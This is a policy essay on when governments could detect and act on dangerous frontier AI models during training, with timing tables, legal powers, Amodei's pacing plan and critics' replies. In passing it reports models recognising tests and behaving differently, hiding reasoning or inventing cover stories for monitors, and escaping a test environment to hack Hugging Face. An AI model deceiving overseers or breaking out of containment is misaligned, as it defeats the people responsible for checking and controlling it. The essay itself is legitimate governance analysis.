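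The O'Brien-Fleming limits, which are strictest at the first look, make sense for claims that a drug works, but they are wrong for a series of checkpoint tests because they could delay a warning about a dangerous model. If five tests each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 23%, and each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% to keep the total at 5%. In practice, the errors would probably overlap, because developers tend to reuse the same tasks. A regulator might also prefer more false alarms to a missed danger.

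Unlike a corroded reactor cap, a model might also recognize a test and behave differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues list this among the limits of the older analogies, along with speed, national borders and irreversible harms. They still draw principles from bank supervision and other precedents, but reject the idea that these examples prove the same arrangements would work for AI.

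## Would mid-run visibility warn governments early enough to act?

Early access helps only if a government can still do something with what it learns. A warning is usable if officials have time to confirm the danger and decide how to respond before the model could cause harm. For any run, the time left over is:

margin = H − V − T − D

- V is the day the government learns of the danger.
- T is the number of days testers need to confirm it.
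- D is the number of days officials then need to decide.
- H is the first day the model could cause the harm.

The lead time is H − V. If testing the model and deciding how to respond take longer than that, the government's decision comes too late.

Suppose each takes 14 days in the example run. Some harms can start with internal use on day 130, while others can't start until the public has the model on day 190.

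| Government learns of the danger | Decision | Compared with internal use | Compared with release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 50 (March 11), halfway through pretraining | Day 78 (April 8) | 52 days before | 112 days before |
| Day 120 (May 20), a third of the way through post-training | Day 148 (June 17) | 18 days after | 42 days before |
| Day 160 (June 29), when a 30-day review before release opens | Day 188 (July 27) | 58 days after | 2 days before |

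A warning has to arrive by day 102, two days after pretraining ends, for governments to act before internal use begins. Almost any danger that first appears in post-training, as Astra's hacking skills did, would appear too late. A 30-day review before release starts 30 days after internal use begins, so it can't prevent harm from the first month of that use, however quickly officials work.

Training also continues while officials deliberate. Between day 50 and day 78, the example run's compute grows by 56%, so officials would be deciding about a more capable model than the one the testers examined.

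### Which assumption matters most?

The baseline case assumes the government learns of a danger on day 90, near the end of pretraining. Testing and deciding take 14 days each, which leaves 12 days before internal use. Each row of the table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Favorable value | Margin in days | Unfavorable value | Margin in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day the government learns of the danger | Day 50 | 52 | Day 160 | −58 |
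| Time to decide | 3 days | 23 | 70 days | −44 |
| First possible harm | Release, day 190 | 72 | Internal use, day 130 | 12 |
| Time to test | 2 days | 24 | 60 days | −34 |

The testing and decision times come from real cases. UK AISI took about two days to get from a first jailbreak of Fable 5 to several steps of an attack. Testers took two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. In 2001, NRC staff concluded that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant should not wait, and about ten weeks later the agency told the plant's owner about its draft shutdown order.

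The day the government learns of the danger affects the margin most, moving it by 110 days. Reporting rules can bring that day closer to when the developer could first measure the danger. The delay from quarterly reporting could use up the whole margin. But no rule can reveal an ability before the model has it, and forecasts are weakest for abilities that smaller models lack.

A government has more control over the time it takes to test and decide. If it built its tests beforehand and agreed with the developer on which results would trigger which responses, it might need three days to test and two to decide. It could then respond to a danger found on day 120 by day 125, five days before internal use instead of 18 days after. Looking at earlier checkpoints would help testers prepare, even if those checkpoints were harmless.

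Many governments would find it hard to prepare. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Testing may also get slower as models improve. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites people familiar with Anthropic and OpenAI's most advanced internal models, who said that some of these models hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for human monitors. If so, a quick test that finds nothing would be less reassuring.

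### Internal use as the start of the risk

Day 130 is an assumption, because developers don't normally publish when staff start using a new model. But they clearly do serious work with models before release. Mills, who drew on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

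Internal use can also begin in stages. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened monitoring. When harm first becomes possible may therefore depend on how much a developer lets the model do and how closely staff watch it.

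A model can cause harm even before its developer starts using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had compromised Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026). If a test can cause harm, a government can't wait for the results before asking for safeguards. The developer has to isolate the testing environment and have monitoring in place before the test begins.

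Mid-run visibility may also give governments no lead time against theft, because a thief could copy and use a checkpoint as soon as it has a dangerous ability. To act in time, governments would need either a forecast that the ability is coming or a general rule that developers must secure every frontier run from the start.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills also reports that people at both companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. If the companies did this, a government check triggered by release would never happen, although the models could still escape, be stolen or help build more capable successors.

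### When models follow one another quickly

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 84 days after Mythos 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 69 days after it announced GPT-5.6. Both gaps are less than half the length of the example run. To release models this often, a developer must either work on several runs at once or produce more than one release from the same pretrained model.

The second approach leaves outsiders much less time. If a developer applies new post-training to an existing pretrained model on the example run's schedule, internal use starts after 30 days. Testing and deciding take 28 of those days, so the government would need a warning within the first two.

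Faster runs would have a similar effect. If the example run took half as long, with every stage shortened in proportion, internal use would start on day 65. A danger visible halfway through pretraining, now day 25, would lead to a decision on day 53, leaving a margin of 12 days instead of 52. Testing and deciding wouldn't necessarily take less time, because they depend largely on how fast people and institutions work.

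Several overlapping runs would also need the same testers. A team that can examine one checkpoint in two weeks would need six weeks to examine checkpoints from three developers one at a time.

### What could a government do with a warning?

The simplest response is to ask the developer to cooperate, as the administration did over the release of GPT-5.6. During a run, officials could ask a developer to improve its security, postpone internal use, keep the model away from certain tools, or let more evaluators test it. They could also alert the companies that would have to defend against the model. None of these steps requires ending the run, but without a law the developer can refuse the requests.

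Governments have weaker powers to halt training than they have over finished models. The United States has no federal law designed to stop a frontier training run. An export-control letter like the one about Fable 5 could disrupt a run by barring foreign staff from the model, but it would not clearly require the remaining staff to stop.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. These powers mainly cover models on the European market, so a company could challenge their use against a run months before sale. California can penalize a developer for breaking SB 53 but can't block a run under that law. The SAFE draft comes closest of the three bills in Congress to providing that power, since it would let the Commerce Department order a halt in an emergency.

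A halt also does little about a danger that already exists. If a checkpoint from day 50 can carry out serious cyberattacks, stopping the run on day 78 prevents further improvement but leaves the checkpoint in storage. Officials would still need the developer to secure or delete the file and to stop staff from using it. Stopping a run is more valuable while the danger is still developing, but the evidence of danger is usually less certain at that stage.

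### Amodei's November 2026 plan

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the most detailed proposal from a leading developer for legal powers over unfinished models. It outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development.

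Under the proposal quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model and again when it started using the model internally. Government agencies, or private organizations they license, would test the model, and embedded evaluators would check that the company's safety practices worked as it described. The government could block training, internal deployment or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but it would have to follow a defined process rather than make secret, arbitrary decisions.

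In the example run, the required assessments would fall on about day 0 and day 130. Between those dates, the government would depend on the embedded evaluators to notice a danger and, if the law allowed it, report it directly.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Developers already do some of this, for example by having a model write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme version, in which each model designs its successor without humans intervening or understanding the process. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

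If the wait begins when training ends on day 160, it lasts until day 220 or day 250. If the government learned of a self-improvement danger on day 160, a decision would come on day 188, at least 32 days before the model could legally help build its successor. Without the wait, the decision would come 58 days after internal use began. The wait delays the first possible harm of this kind by 90 to 120 days, about as much time as the government would gain by learning of the danger on day 50 instead of day 160.

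Delaying a developer's use of a new model to improve future models wouldn't help if the model escapes during a test or is stolen. It also wouldn't delay release, so the example run's customers would get the model at least 30 days before the developer's own researchers could use it for that work. Lawmakers would have to specify how to stop a rival from using the released model for the same purpose. They would also have to cover checkpoints explicitly, because staff in the example run start using the model 30 days before training ends.

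Amodei considers two ways to control the overall pace. The government could limit the computing power companies use for AI research and development, or block new models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. The second also depends much more on mid-run visibility, since officials have to know what a model can do and how well its developer can control it.

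### Anthropic's own delay and its estimated effect

Anthropic has taken some of these steps voluntarily, including its 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment. Anthropic could delay the run again if its progress on safety and security isn't good enough by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

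The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has estimated how much time such measures would gain. Gould and Bostock used the group's model in a separate analysis of delays to artificial superintelligence (ASI), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers repeat the waiting periods as AI improves.

| Measure | Analysis | What it delays | Estimated delay |
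|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
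| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay has such a small effect because the company's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods and experimenting while the main run is on hold, so the company recovers much of the lost progress once the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. A waiting period has a larger effect because it recurs with each new model, but researchers can still use the previous model, which is only a little less capable.

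These medians come from analyses that share the same model, which has very wide uncertainty, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also measure when an ability arrives, not how well prepared a developer is for a particular run. Anthropic's security staff get the full six weeks to protect the next model's parameters before pretraining begins, even if dangerous capabilities appear only two or three days later than they otherwise would.

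### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs, particularly if they sell one family of models, but companies with many small custom models can't. VandeHei and Allen note in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that people can download and modify.

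The strength of the objection depends on which companies a law covers. A rule limited to the largest training runs would exempt most small custom models. But if a rule treated every customized version of a frontier model as a new frontier model, many businesses would face duties written for Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup that wanted to train a frontier model would also have to pay for assessments and host evaluators before it had much revenue, though this might cost little compared with the chips.

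Critics who want a longer slowdown say the plan does too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when he thinks the driver should stop. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Even if each generation's 14-day wait delayed everything by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

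Lifland also wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

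Lifland supports giving the government power to block training but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgment calls, because nobody can yet assess these risks precisely. To control the pace of AI development, the AI Futures Project therefore prefers limits on research compute. These limits depend less on knowing what an unfinished model can do, but they require reliable accounts of how developers use their chips.

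Other companies have endorsed parts of the idea. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI can surpass humans, and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. But VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing.

### The case for looking early

Early visibility is most useful for harms that can occur without a model's release. Checks near release come too late for a model that breaks out of a test, improves its successor or gets stolen during training. In the example run, the government could learn of a danger on day 50 and still have 52 days before internal use began. A 30-day review could not give that much warning, and a company that kept its model internal might never undergo one.

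For supporters, even a rough early sign that a run is doing better than its developer expected is enough to justify scheduling testers, checking the security of the checkpoints and asking who may use the model. If the sign turns out to be wrong, these steps cost little compared with the run. Early visibility can also shorten the later parts of the process, because officials who have followed a model for months don't have to learn about it from scratch in the two weeks before a decision.

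Mid-run visibility is weakest against a danger that appears suddenly in post-training. Continuous access would reveal the danger sooner than a quarterly report, but in the example run, even an instant warning on day 120 would leave only ten days before internal use, which would be of little help to a government with slow procedures.

### The case for checks near release

A test near release examines nearly the same model and safeguards that the public will get. The dispute over Fable 5 was about its safeguards, which mid-run tests of a bare checkpoint could not have assessed. For harms that require public access, a review that opens on day 160 can still lead to a decision on day 188, two days before release. A government with power to delay the release could take longer.

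Early tests may also produce more false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 100 runs produce a dangerous model. Suppose also that mid-run tests flag 80% of the dangerous runs and 20% of the harmless ones, while tests near release flag 90% of the dangerous runs and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Time of the test | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
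| Mid-run | 4 | 19 | 17% |
| Near release | 4.5 | 4.75 | 49% |

If every alarm from the mid-run tests stopped a run for 28 days, 19 harmless runs would each lose nearly 10^26 operations of training. Officials might start to ignore the alarms, or developers might stop cooperating. An alarm could instead trigger a closer examination while training continued. This would avoid most of that loss, but the model could become more capable in the meantime.

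This argument is much weaker if internal use is dangerous. It also depends on companies waiting for a government's answer when a competitor may release first, which is hard to guarantee in a voluntary system.

### The case for resilience after release

Some people doubt that governments can reliably catch dangerous models at any stage and would put more effort into defending against them. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that safety requires open collaboration and "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A week earlier, the company said in a statement quoted by ABC News that it had detected and analyzed the attack largely with its own AI. Better defenses would help against a model from a hidden run, a foreign developer or a small company below every reporting threshold, and against a danger that every test had missed.

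Sacks's point about the many small custom models fits this view better than it fits a demand for no rules. Officials can't follow thousands of models through training, but software companies can fix vulnerabilities that any of those models might exploit.

Building resilience still takes time, however, and information about unreleased models can give defenders more of it. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group, according to VandeHei and Allen. Defenders had a chance to start work before the public could use the models.

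Some dangers take a long time to defend against. A company might fix a software flaw in days, but replacing an encryption standard across the internet takes years, and stockpiling protection against a new biological weapon could take months even after scientists know what to make. Relying on resilience is most reasonable where defenders can respond quickly and the first attacks would do limited damage.

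### The facts that divide the three positions

People disagree about when dangerous abilities become measurable. OpenAI reported finding Astra's skills during reinforcement learning, but outsiders don't know whether the right test would have detected them in an earlier checkpoint. Early access could give governments weeks to act before internal use if such abilities usually appear during pretraining. If they usually appear late in post-training, governments would depend more on fast decisions, strict containment and waiting periods.

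The positions also differ over how much harm a model can do before release. The Hugging Face incident shows that serious harm is possible during testing, but not how often it will happen or how large it could become. Concentrating on release is reasonable for someone who thinks the public's misuse of models is the main danger, but not for someone who worries more about AI speeding up its own development, because that starts inside the company.

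The value of blocking a run also depends on how soon other developers match the dangerous model. If a rival or a freely available model gains the same ability two months later, blocking the run gives defenders only about two months to prepare. The delay could last long enough to develop safeguards that don't exist yet if rivals are years behind. A government that could block every frontier run in its own country would still leave foreign developers free to continue, which is why Lifland wants an agreement with China.

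The last disagreement is over whether governments would act on an early warning. The case for early visibility assumes that officials would act on incomplete evidence, before anyone has been hurt, against a company that stands to lose a great deal. The Commerce Department acted within days against Fable 5, a public model, but the NRC dropped its planned shutdown of Davis-Besse. No government is publicly known to have had to decide whether to act against an AI model still in training.
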